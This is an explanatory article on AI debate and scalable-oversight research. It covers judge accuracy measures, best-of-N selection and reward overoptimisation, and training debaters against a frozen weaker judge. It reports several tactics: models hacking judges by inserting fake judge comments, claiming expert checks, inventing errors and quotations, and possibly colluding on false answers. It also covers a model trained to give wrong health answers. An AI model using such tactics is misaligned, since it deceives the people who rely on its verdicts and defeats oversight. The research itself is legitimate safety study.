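On LessWrong, where the team posted its results, a reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 can make debate look better than it is. The measure gives higher scores to judges that say yes and no about equally often, and consultancy pushes judges towards saying yes. If half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, but one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40.

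The team replied by calculating how much of the gain such an effect could explain. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the actual gain was 14 points. The team also used Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and is zero for any judge that guesses. Debate significantly improved this measure in all five pairings that the team counts as successes.

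Debate's advantage therefore isn't an artefact of the measure, but the choice of measure does change its size.

| Pairing | Gain in accuracy, in points | Gain in balanced accuracy, in points | Gain in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | +10.8 | +14.0 | +14.0 |
| Opus, logic | +10.9 | +13.1 | +15.7 |
| Larger Qwen pair, code | +7.6 | +14.3 | +14.0 |
| Larger Qwen pair, mathematics | +2.5 | +6.3 | +15.5 |
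| gpt-oss, mathematics | +5.0 | +5.8 | +6.4 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. In four of the pairings it gives much the same result as macro-F1. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, however, macro-F1 makes the gain look more than twice as large as balanced accuracy does, and six times as large as accuracy does.

The same reader also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, so the protocol is a more elaborate form of grading rather than a test of debate. The results for rebuttals support this objection, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening, which is a single independent review. In the three pairs that benefited on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it saw any later speeches.

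The team accepted that its debates weren't adversarial, a choice it had made to keep the comparison with open consultancy fair. It plans to train models with both cooperative and competitive rewards. In its proposed cooperative game, one side gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both get nothing if the answer is right and lose if it is wrong. Training may also change what the critic learns. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to persuade a judge of the right solution was considerably harder for a critic than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

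The evidence so far for a capability floor concerns critics that try to classify answers correctly. A judge that can benefit from their help may still be too weak to handle a critic rewarded for misleading it.

### When both debaters are wrong

Most debate experiments guarantee that one side defends the right answer. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested what happens without that guarantee. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote and defended their own solution to a Python programming task, and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged whether both, only one or neither was right. When both were wrong, the judge was correct 11% of the time under debate and 62% under consultancy, where the two AIs didn't respond to each other.

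The speeches caused the difference. The judge accepted 30% of the wrong solutions when it read only the solutions, 39% with consultancy, and 90% with debate. Compared with reading the solutions alone, debate changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Consultancy changed only 4.6%.

Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that at least one must be right. That inference is sound when an experimenter has ensured that one of them is right. When both are wrong, each can still refute the other's weak objections, which makes both solutions look better tested than they are.

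The size of the effect is in doubt, because Elasky and colleagues later attributed the 90% figure to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. In one task, the instructions asked for a series covering every day in a date range, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters' programs produced ten and the judge accepted them, so the experiment counted a reasonable verdict as an error. Elasky and Nakasako had repaired part of the benchmark before their experiment, but a later review found problems in 57% of the original tasks. Some of the answers counted as "both wrong" were probably right, which would make the debate judge look worse than it was and the consultancy judge look better. The team has since abandoned both this benchmark and the two-proposer format, so it is hard to say how much of the 51-point difference would remain with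 sound tests and instructions.

Shared errors also appear in the later experiments, which used different tasks. The critic agreed with about 22% of Gemini's wrong answers, 27% of the larger Qwen model's and 51% of Opus's. The judges accepted similar shares of the same models' wrong answers, at 22%, 33% and 47% respectively. In a pilot mathematics debate, the proposer answered 300 to a problem about sharing out sweets. The critic checked the arithmetic and endorsed the answer, but did not question the proposer's reading of the problem, which was probably where the mistake lay. According to the behaviour labels, critics that endorsed wrong answers had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem in 85–100% of cases.

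A proposer and critic that are copies of one model can make the same mistake without intending to deceive. They could also deliberately agree on a false answer, leaving the judge without an objection to check. A competitive reward gives each side a reason to break such an agreement, but it doesn't help with an error that neither side can see. Penalising both for agreeing on a wrong answer requires someone to know that it is wrong. A critic from a different developer might help, but in all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs the critic, proposer and judge came from one developer.

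### Letting the AIs settle the disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes an alternative to debate for judges too weak to follow one. Two AIs from different developers answer a hard question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict, says who has the better argument on each, and then keeps its answer or switches to the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and then the judge reviews the outcome. In the debates used for comparison, neither AI could change its answer.

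The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They used 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks, keeping only those on which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. On their own, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B, answered about 20% of these questions correctly.

| Method | Accuracy, averaged over all conditions |
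|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two AIs, without a judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of benchmark, judge and AI pair, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. It led in 11 of 12 when the researchers balanced the questions so that each AI was right about half the time.

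In every debate, one of the two debaters was right, so picking one at random would give 50% accuracy. Debate therefore helped these judges by narrowing the options to two, but its arguments didn't help them choose. The judges did better with two independent consultants, which suggests that the exchange between debaters made the choice harder. These judges seem too weak to benefit from debaters' arguments on questions this difficult.

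Disagreement resolution avoids the problem by leaving the judge very little to decide. The AIs reached agreement on about 98% of questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. If they agree on the right answer in a share $c$ of questions and still disagree in a share $d$, and the judge picks the right side of a disagreement with probability $q$, then approximately

$$\text{disagreement resolution: } c+dq \qquad \text{debate: } q$$

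When $d$ is close to zero, accuracy under disagreement resolution is roughly $c$ however strong the judge is, while accuracy under debate rises with the judge's ability. The two accuracies are equal when $q$ is about equal to $c$. Disagreement resolution averaged 56.5% accuracy for GPT-4o and Claude, so debate should do better with any judge that can pick the better side more than 56.5% of the time.

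This fits the finding that disagreement resolution beat debate only with the weakest judges. To test this, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone on each benchmark. They left out the GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 pair because the judges barely differed in ability on its questions. For GPT-4o and Claude, two independent consultants averaged 59.3%, against 56.5% for disagreement resolution and 52.2% for debate, the two interactive protocols. A very weak judge may therefore do best by consulting the AIs separately.

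The approach also assumes that both AIs follow their instructions and reason honestly. Its designers say that debate is similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they tested neither protocol with one. The AIs' behavior suggests that disagreement resolution might be easier for a deceiver to exploit than debate. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its decisions, and in 36% of all its decisions it switched from the right answer to the wrong one. A deceiver that persuaded its partner to switch would rarely need to do more to convince the judge, because the judges accepted nearly every answer on which the AIs agreed.

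## Raising the pressure on the judge without training

An experimenter can test how a judge copes with arguments selected to win, without any training. The AI writes many arguments for each question, the judge scores them, and the experimenter submits only those that score well. Selecting the best of 16 attempts, for example, gives a preview of a more persuasive model that always argues that well. The experimenter can also raise or lower the selection pressure after collecting the arguments.

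### Two ways to select

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection on their debaters. The model writes N arguments, and only the highest-scoring one is used. On average, the best of 4 scores at the 80th percentile of what the model writes, and the best of 16 scores at the 94th.

Selection also brings out the judge's weaknesses, without making the model any more capable. Suppose 5% of a model's arguments for a false answer contain a trick that always gets the judge's top score. The trick reaches the judge 5% of the time with one draw, 19% with 4 draws, 56% with 16, and 96% with 64.

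Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and selected answers by the imitators' scores. Their measure of pressure was the KL divergence, which describes how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual output. For best-of-N it is

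$$\text{KL}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 0 for a single draw, 1.8 for N = 16 and 10 for N = 60,000, the most they tried. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the imitator's errors eat into it. The true score rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the imitator's score keeps rising. The team chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

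Gao and colleagues also tried a model five times larger. Its true score peaked at almost the same KL and differed from the imitator's score by almost the same amount. The amount of selection therefore seems to have mattered more than the model's ability, although they compared only two sizes of GPT-3.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods. But Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an imperfect judge isn't enough to cause it. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so more selection does no harm.

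Better-informed judges can withstand more selection, but the improvement is slow. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) selected from up to 8,192 answers and trained the imitator on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best true score they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. In the simplest form of that law, this 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

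Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, which puts less pressure on the judge by choosing at random from the top share of options instead of always taking the best. Suppose a model has 100 possible arguments and the judge's favourite is a trick. The model submits the trick every time if it always takes the favourite, one time in ten if it chooses at random from the top ten, and one time in a hundred if it chooses at random from all 100.

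MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives a guarantee, proved by Taylor, that choosing from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of choosing from the whole range, because no option becomes more than ten times as likely. How much protection this gives depends on the starting range. If 5% of ordinary arguments deceive the judge, up to half of those in the top 10% might.

### Four cells out of 36

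A 2026 experiment used quantilisation to vary the pressure on the judge in both consultancy and debate. It built on a test in the 2018 debate paper, in which a judge classified an image from a few revealed pixels. In the 2026 version, the judge, a small neural network, saw four of the 36 cells in each image and had to pick one of ten classes. The images came from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Each collection also had a "whitened" version, with the simplest statistical differences between classes removed, for a total of six datasets.

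The agents choosing the cells were search programs with access to the judge's response to each of the 58,905 possible sets of four. In consultancy, one agent named a class and showed the cells that made the judge most confident in it. In debate, an opponent chose half the cells to try to lower the judge's confidence in that class, and both sides played perfectly.

The judge had learned from randomly chosen cells and was then frozen, so it didn't learn from the agents' choices. At full pressure, the agents always took the best cells, and at zero pressure they chose cells at random. Even at zero pressure, though, the agent named the class with the best expected score, which was the class the judge favoured on average across all 58,905 sets of cells. This gave the agent a strong start, since on MNIST that class was correct 94% of the time, while the judge was right 61% of the time from one random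 set.

The table gives answer accuracy, the share of images for which the agent named the right class.

| Images | Zero pressure | Consultancy, full pressure | Four-turn debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
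| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Accuracy under consultancy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. The three largest falls were all on whitened images, where the judge had only subtle cues to go on. Accuracy under debate stayed roughly flat, ending between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than it started, with a noticeable fall only on whitened CIFAR-10. Debate finished 4.8 to 22.9 points ahead of consultancy.

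A consultant has so many sets of cells to choose from that it can often find one that makes a shirt look like a bag to the judge. An opponent that picks two of the four cells can usually prevent this mistake.

But even at its best pressure setting, debate beat the zero-pressure result by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four datasets. Averaging the judge's opinion over random cells would have done almost as well. Much larger gains were possible. On whitened FashionMNIST, debate's best answer accuracy was 75%, while the judge could reach 97% when a helper picked cells to support the class chosen by a classifier that saw the whole image.

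Debate looks worse than consultancy when measured by judge accuracy. On five of the six datasets, the judge in consultancy became more accurate as pressure rose, because the consultant found more informative cells, and its accuracy fell only near full pressure. With each protocol at its best setting, the judge was more accurate in consultancy on four datasets. In debate, a stronger opponent made the agent's named class slightly more likely to be right but made the judge less accurate, because the opponent had filled half the visible cells with material meant to lower the judge's confidence.

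The experimenters conclude that the opponent mainly limited judge hacking. It kept the agent away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge, but it didn't help the judge settle harder questions, the advantage expected from complexity theory.

### Judges that learned the protocol

If the opponent only limits how much the other agent can mislead the judge, the advantage of having an opponent should disappear once the judge is hard to fool. The experimenters tested this by training judges on the cells that each protocol produced. The agents searched for their best play against the current judge, the judge learned from the result and the true class, and the agents searched again. To save time, they considered 1,296 plays per image rather than all of them. The table shows answer accuracy when the judge could see which class the agent had named, with ranges covering three scoring rules for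 debate.

| Protocol | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Two-turn debate | 93.4–94.1% | 75.4–76.2% |
| Four-turn debate | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

Two-turn debate was about as good as consultancy, and four-turn debate was clearly worse. The experimenters found no clear explanation for the difference. Limited search may have caused it, because a debater in four-turn debate considered only six cells at each turn. With exact search against the frozen judge, two-turn and four-turn debate had nearly identical answer accuracy.

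These judges had mostly learned to believe the agent. Believing it worked because they also learned to lower their confidence when the cells contradicted the named class, so the agent gained less from false claims. They made little use of the contest between the two sides. When the experimenters hid which side had revealed each cell, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points and sometimes rose.

One scoring rule let the opponent name a class too, and rewarded each side by how far its class beat the other's. This had an unexpected flaw, because if both named the same class, neither gained anything from showing useful cells. Judges that couldn't see the named classes were then right only about 58% of the time on MNIST, no better than with random cells. Letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells were visible avoided the problem.

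Training the judge also reversed the effect of pressure on consultancy. On whitened FashionMNIST, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.6% when the consultant searched 1,296 sets of cells instead of 324. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 44.9% to 47.0% when the search grew from 144 sets to 1,296. Each figure comes from a single training run with its own judge, but the results suggest that consultancy gets worse under pressure only when the judge has weaknesses it can't unlearn.

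Human overseers are probably more like the frozen judge, because training a judge in this way requires correct answers, which nobody will have for questions beyond human ability. Limiting judge hacking would then be valuable even if it isn't the advantage that theory predicts. The zero-pressure alternative is also less likely to work outside this experiment, because random cells of an image are informative, while random lines of a book rarely answer a question about it.

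Images also limit how much the agents can argue. Letting them attach a one-bit message to each cell barely changed accuracy, and they mostly used the bits to repeat the class they had already named. A judge with limited reasoning might gain more from arguments in words, which can supply some of the reasoning it would otherwise have to do itself.

### Fifty solutions and fifty attacks on each

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment applied selection to language models. It wanted a cheap way to test debate protocols before training models with them, so it measured answer accuracy instead of judge accuracy. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical theorems from miniF2F to be proved in Lean, a language whose proofs software can check. In an initial check, the main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved each question in 5%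 to 60% of its attempts. The main judge was the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

The procedure, called nested best-of-N, works backwards from the judge's verdicts:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 attacks on each solution.
2. The judge reads each solution with each attack and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, a program calculates the average probability the judge would give if the critic submitted the most damaging of $m$ attacks.
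4. The program ranks the solutions by this average and finds how often each would be the best of $n$ random draws.

Answer accuracy is the chance that the solution selected in the last step is correct. Adding a rebuttal means writing 20 replies to every attack, which takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500 per question.

The team can change $n$ and $m$ without collecting new samples. In a pool of 50, the solution ranked $r$ from the bottom is the best of $n$ draws with probability

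$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n$$

With $n=10$, the top solution is selected 18% of the time, and the top five together 65% of the time.

An invented example with two solutions and two attacks on each shows how a critic can help. The numbers are the judge's probabilities that each solution is correct.

| | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.80 | 0.70 |
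| First attack | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Second attack | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Average over both attacks | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Most damaging attack | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Selection picks the wrong solution without a critic but the right one with a critic, whether the program averages the attacks or uses only the most damaging one.

The real results followed a similar pattern on programming problems. As selection against the judge alone increased from one draw to 20, the judge approved more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. On the grid puzzles, the same pressure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Whether a judge is exploitable can therefore depend on the kind of task.

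Adding a critic stopped the decline on programming problems and reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. To test whether the benefit came only from extra text, the team gave the proposer a larger thinking budget instead of a critic. Debate still did better on programming problems and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on the Lean proofs.

A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles. On Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy and led the judge to approve more proofs. This may be because the instructions required the proposer to defend its proof and never concede. If the critic said a lemma didn't exist, the proposer had to name the lemma and explain why it applied. The judge couldn't look the lemma up or run the proof checker, so a confident defence of a broken proof could easily win. A proposer defending a program had to trace it on a particular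 input, which the judge could at least follow.

### Why a stronger critic made little difference

Selecting the critic's most damaging attacks made almost no difference to answer accuracy in any of the three domains, across several debaters and judges. In the invented example, the average attack is already enough to put the right solution ahead, so a stronger one wouldn't change the outcome. The same may have been true of the real questions, since accuracy was close to its ceiling in some conditions. The team also suspects that it put too little pressure on the proposer for a stronger critic to matter. Its estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit or harm.

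The results varied by question. Stronger attacks helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually because the critic found an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest attacks included no such input, and selecting them lowered accuracy.

One successful attack is less reassuring than it looks. The problem was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network with several arms. The proposer's formula was wrong but gave the right result for the example in the question. A weak attack used the case of two arms of length one, but a calculation error made the formula appear correct, and the judge was left 59% confident in the program. A strong attack used the same case but gave the answer as 4 and the formula's result as 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

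The correct answer is 5. The first move always reaches the end of one arm, and getting from there to the end of the other takes four moves on average. The critic was right that the formula failed, but its own figure was wrong, and it still completely persuaded the judge. Selection picked out the attack that worked on the judge, and the judge doesn't seem to have checked the arithmetic.

A follow-up analysis posted with the results offers another reason why critic selection added so little. The score for an "unselected" critic was already an average over 50 attacks on each solution, which made it much steadier than a score from a single attack. In the analysis, this averaging had a large effect, while favouring the most damaging attacks had hardly any effect except in programming debates with rebuttals.

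The image experiment supports the same conclusion, since averaging a weak judge's judgments over many random views produced nearly all the accuracy that debate achieved. Part of debate's apparent benefit in both experiments may therefore come from consulting the judge many times. A judge who reads one debate and gives one verdict would not provide that part of the benefit.

### What selection can't find

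Best-of-N can only return something the model has written. If a trick turns up in one argument in a million, selecting the best of 20 finds it about once in 50,000 questions. Wahi explains that changing a model's weights can make very unlikely behaviour common across many inputs, so training could make the model use the same trick routinely. The image agents avoided the limit of sampling by searching every possible set of cells, but nobody can list every possible argument.

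Tests that imitate training with selected samples can't produce new answers either. Aouad and colleagues found that their law held for both best-of-N and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but the idealised version only reweighted the same 8,192 answers per question.

Selection also starts afresh with each question. Suppose a judge gives a higher score to any solution that ends with a claim to have tested every edge case. Best-of-N benefits only when one of the samples happens to include that claim, whereas a trained model could learn to add it every time. Arcadia Alignment lists such universal judge hacking among the things it can't study with its method.

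Searching for better prompts can uncover such habits without training the model, because the winning prompt applies to every later question. Wahi describes a revised prompt that copied the vocabulary an AI judge preferred. The judge then passed 80.0% of the model's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

Some evidence suggests that selection has effects similar to those of early training. Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the imitator's score and found similar curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The Arcadia team relies partly on this resemblance, but admits that it is less clear with two players. A decline under selection is therefore a useful warning about training against the same frozen judge, but a flat curve up to best-of-20 is only weak evidence about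 a model trained for thousands of steps. Kenton and colleagues tested that case directly, and found less judge hacking when they trained the model through debate.

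## Training models to win over a fixed judge

In earlier training experiments, Arnesen et al. and Radhakrishnan told each debater which answer to defend. Guan and Hou's small models barely learned their debate game. In 2026, two teams let the AI choose its own answer and trained it against a weaker judge. Adding a critic improved the AI's answers in both experiments, but the judge stayed about as reliable as before in one and became much less reliable in the other.

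### How a verdict becomes a reward

At each training step, the model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the judge scores them. The training program then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above average for their question, and less likely to produce answers like the others. Neither the scoring nor the update uses the correct answer. The judge is frozen, meaning that training never updates it, so it still makes the same mistakes at the last step as it did at the first.

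Developers use a model as the judge because often nothing else can supply the score. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that passes its tests and is easy to maintain. No simple program can check maintainability, and people can't keep up when a single attempt may run to millions of tokens.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem and all of them are wrong. The judge rejects seven but accepts the eighth, which opens with a claim that two experts have checked the result. Only the eighth answer earns a reward, so training makes the model more likely to open with such claims. On an easier problem, several correct answers would have earned rewards too, so training would have reinforced the claim less.

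A judge's blind spot therefore does damage only if the model happens to find it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained small models against a range of judges and looked at which trick each model exploited first. It was nearly always the trick with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to which trick came first.

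During training, the model gets better at both the task and pleasing this particular judge, while the judge stays the same. Kenton's team suspects that strong enough optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. The critic is meant to prevent this. It is a copy of the model in training, so it improves as the proposer does and can pass some of that improvement on to the judge.

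After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer from the debate. The critic therefore doesn't have to be honest. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They hope the critic's attacks will work better on flawed solutions than on sound ones.

### A critic on mathematics problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in the AIME, a hard American school math competition, and the team held back half of them for testing. One model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge saw only the finished solution and the criticism, not the model's private reasoning.

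For comparison, the team trained the model without a critic, which amounts to open consultancy with a single speech. In another run, a program rewarded the model whenever its final answer matched the correct answer, which showed roughly how much the model could learn from perfect verdicts.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
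| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Perfect verdicts were worth 4.7 percentage points more than the judge's own, and the critic recovered 2.1 of them:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 45\%$$

The difference is small. The team calculated a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this figure is too confident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% also depends on a single run with true answers.

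The critic made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth both fell. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer who doesn't have the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so without a critic they would stop training at the 72.6% peak only by luck. Comparing the two peaks therefore understates how much the critic helped.

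Debate training was also slower, which may have delayed judge hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. To see whether learning had merely slowed down, they matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Up to about 40% of the way through, later proposers beat the same critic more often. After that, neither side improved consistently, so the steady accuracy doesn't seem to be just the early part of a slower rise and fall.

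The experiment covers only a narrow range of capability gaps between proposer and judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems alone, and the proposer trained with a critic was only eight points ahead at its peak. The proposer also had a whole training run to learn what this judge accepts, an advantage that solve rates don't measure.

Learning to please the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When rewarded for true answers, the model earned much more on problems it had practised than on new ones, but the difference was small when the reward came from the judge. Training on a fifth of the data sharpened this contrast and made judge hacking start sooner. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy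 to fool could teach the model a habit that it uses on all questions.

### What the two sides learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed the problem was flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

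With a critic, the proposer's solutions from late in training didn't show these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally blamed the problem. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Instead, it pointed out steps the proposer had actually skipped or quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Pointing out skipped steps persuaded the judge, but the quibbles seldom won a majority of its votes.

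Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to attack, but training made them behave alike. The critic's reward is the share of votes the proposer loses, so a critic gains nothing by agreeing.

Critics hacked the judge too. They had an advantage because they read a solution before deciding how to attack it. In the early runs without word limits, their criticisms became so long and so successful that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team then limited criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits gave similar results. At 150 words, critics used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but accuracy held up.

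Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training teaches the players to hack the judge by default, unless the rules restrain them. But such rules can also keep the players from helping the judge. A hundred-word limit may leave enough room to point out a wrong multiplication but too little to explain a subtle gap in a long argument, and a weak judge needs the most help with subtle errors.

A similar problem arose when Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Auditors rewarded for how concerning their findings looked learned to manufacture alarming ones. The rewards became harder to exploit when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms from becoming too common.

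Neither remedy transfers easily to debate. When Kenton's team had the judge compare two solutions to the same problem, without a critic, the model hacked that judge faster than it hacked a judge that read a single solution. In debate, the equivalent of a target with nothing to find would be a solution known to be correct, but scalable oversight is for questions where nobody has one.

In another attempt without a critic, the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. Adding a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic, at least in preliminary runs, and neither was allowing debates to end in a draw. The team concludes that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's selection tests suggest otherwise, though perhaps only because they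 put too little pressure on the proposer.

The critic could also have been more useful. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the proposer and trained critics with true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The model could evidently learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but struggled to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed them.

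### Weaker judges and longer debates

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. With these limits, it could hardly solve a competition problem itself and had to rely on the two sides' arguments.

Without a critic, the proposer hacked the weakened judge earlier in training than it had the ordinary judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the weakened judge's reliability, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. The proposer's accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest when it could also reply. With both a critic and a reply, a proposer trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained against the ordinary judge with a critic alone. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, the reply had made no difference, since that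 judge's verdicts were already staying reliable without it.

The weakened judge's correlation with the truth started lower, but with the extra round it fell at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's had with one criticism. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. A judge that is often wrong but doesn't become easier to fool still favours correct answers, only less strongly, so the model learns more slowly. If the judge keeps getting easier to fool, the reward shifts from correct answers to persuasive ones.

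In the debates, critics facing the weakened judge made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Proposers replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. The extra round improved both the answers and the verdicts, but it did not make either side more honest.

The team also tested whether training would correct models instructed to mislead. It told the proposer to give wrong final answers, and in some runs told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to about each protocol's usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. However, misleading critics facing the weakened judge kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing them. An instruction to mislead is a mild form of misalignment, and the researchers left tests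 of models with trained-in deceptive habits for later work.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested something closer to that. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, to give convincing wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on every subject. They then trained it in debates for 256 steps, while instructing it to keep giving wrong answers only on health questions. Accuracy recovered towards its original level on the other subjects, but much more slowly on health questions. Longer debates slowed the recovery further on health questions and slightly on the other subjects.

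This conflicts with the finding that a weak judge benefits from an extra round. One possible reason is that the debaters receive their reward only at the end, so a longer debate makes it harder to tell which decisions earned it. A judge may find a longer debate easier to decide even though the debaters learn less from each verdict.

Judges usually penalised debaters that reasoned about answering health questions badly, so the debaters weren't outwitting the judge on these questions. The choice of judge also made little difference. Health questions made up only about 14% of the training questions, and what the model learned from the rest didn't carry over to them while the instruction was in place. When Brown and colleagues raised the share to half, accuracy recovered at the same rate on both kinds of question. In the experiments by Kenton's team, the instruction to mislead applied to every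 problem, which may be why training removed its effect so easily.

The choice of judge did matter in a simpler experiment by Brown's team. The researchers trained a critic to defer to falsehoods about health and then rewarded it for exposing them. The less often the judge penalised deference, the longer the habit lasted. Even with a judge that always penalised deference, the critic was exposing only 74% of these falsehoods at the end of training, while a critic that had never learned to defer had levelled off near 90% much earlier. Two real models used as judges did slightly worse than artificial judges with the same average rate of penalties. Real judges may keep missing the same falsehoods and so never penalise the critic for deferring to them.

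### Better answers, worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues trained debaters at about the same time as Kenton's team. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B as proposer and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from another company, as judge. They took problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In the short debates, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. In the long debates, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again.

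The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in both versions. It ended higher than under consultancy but lower than in training with true answers. In the long version, however, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

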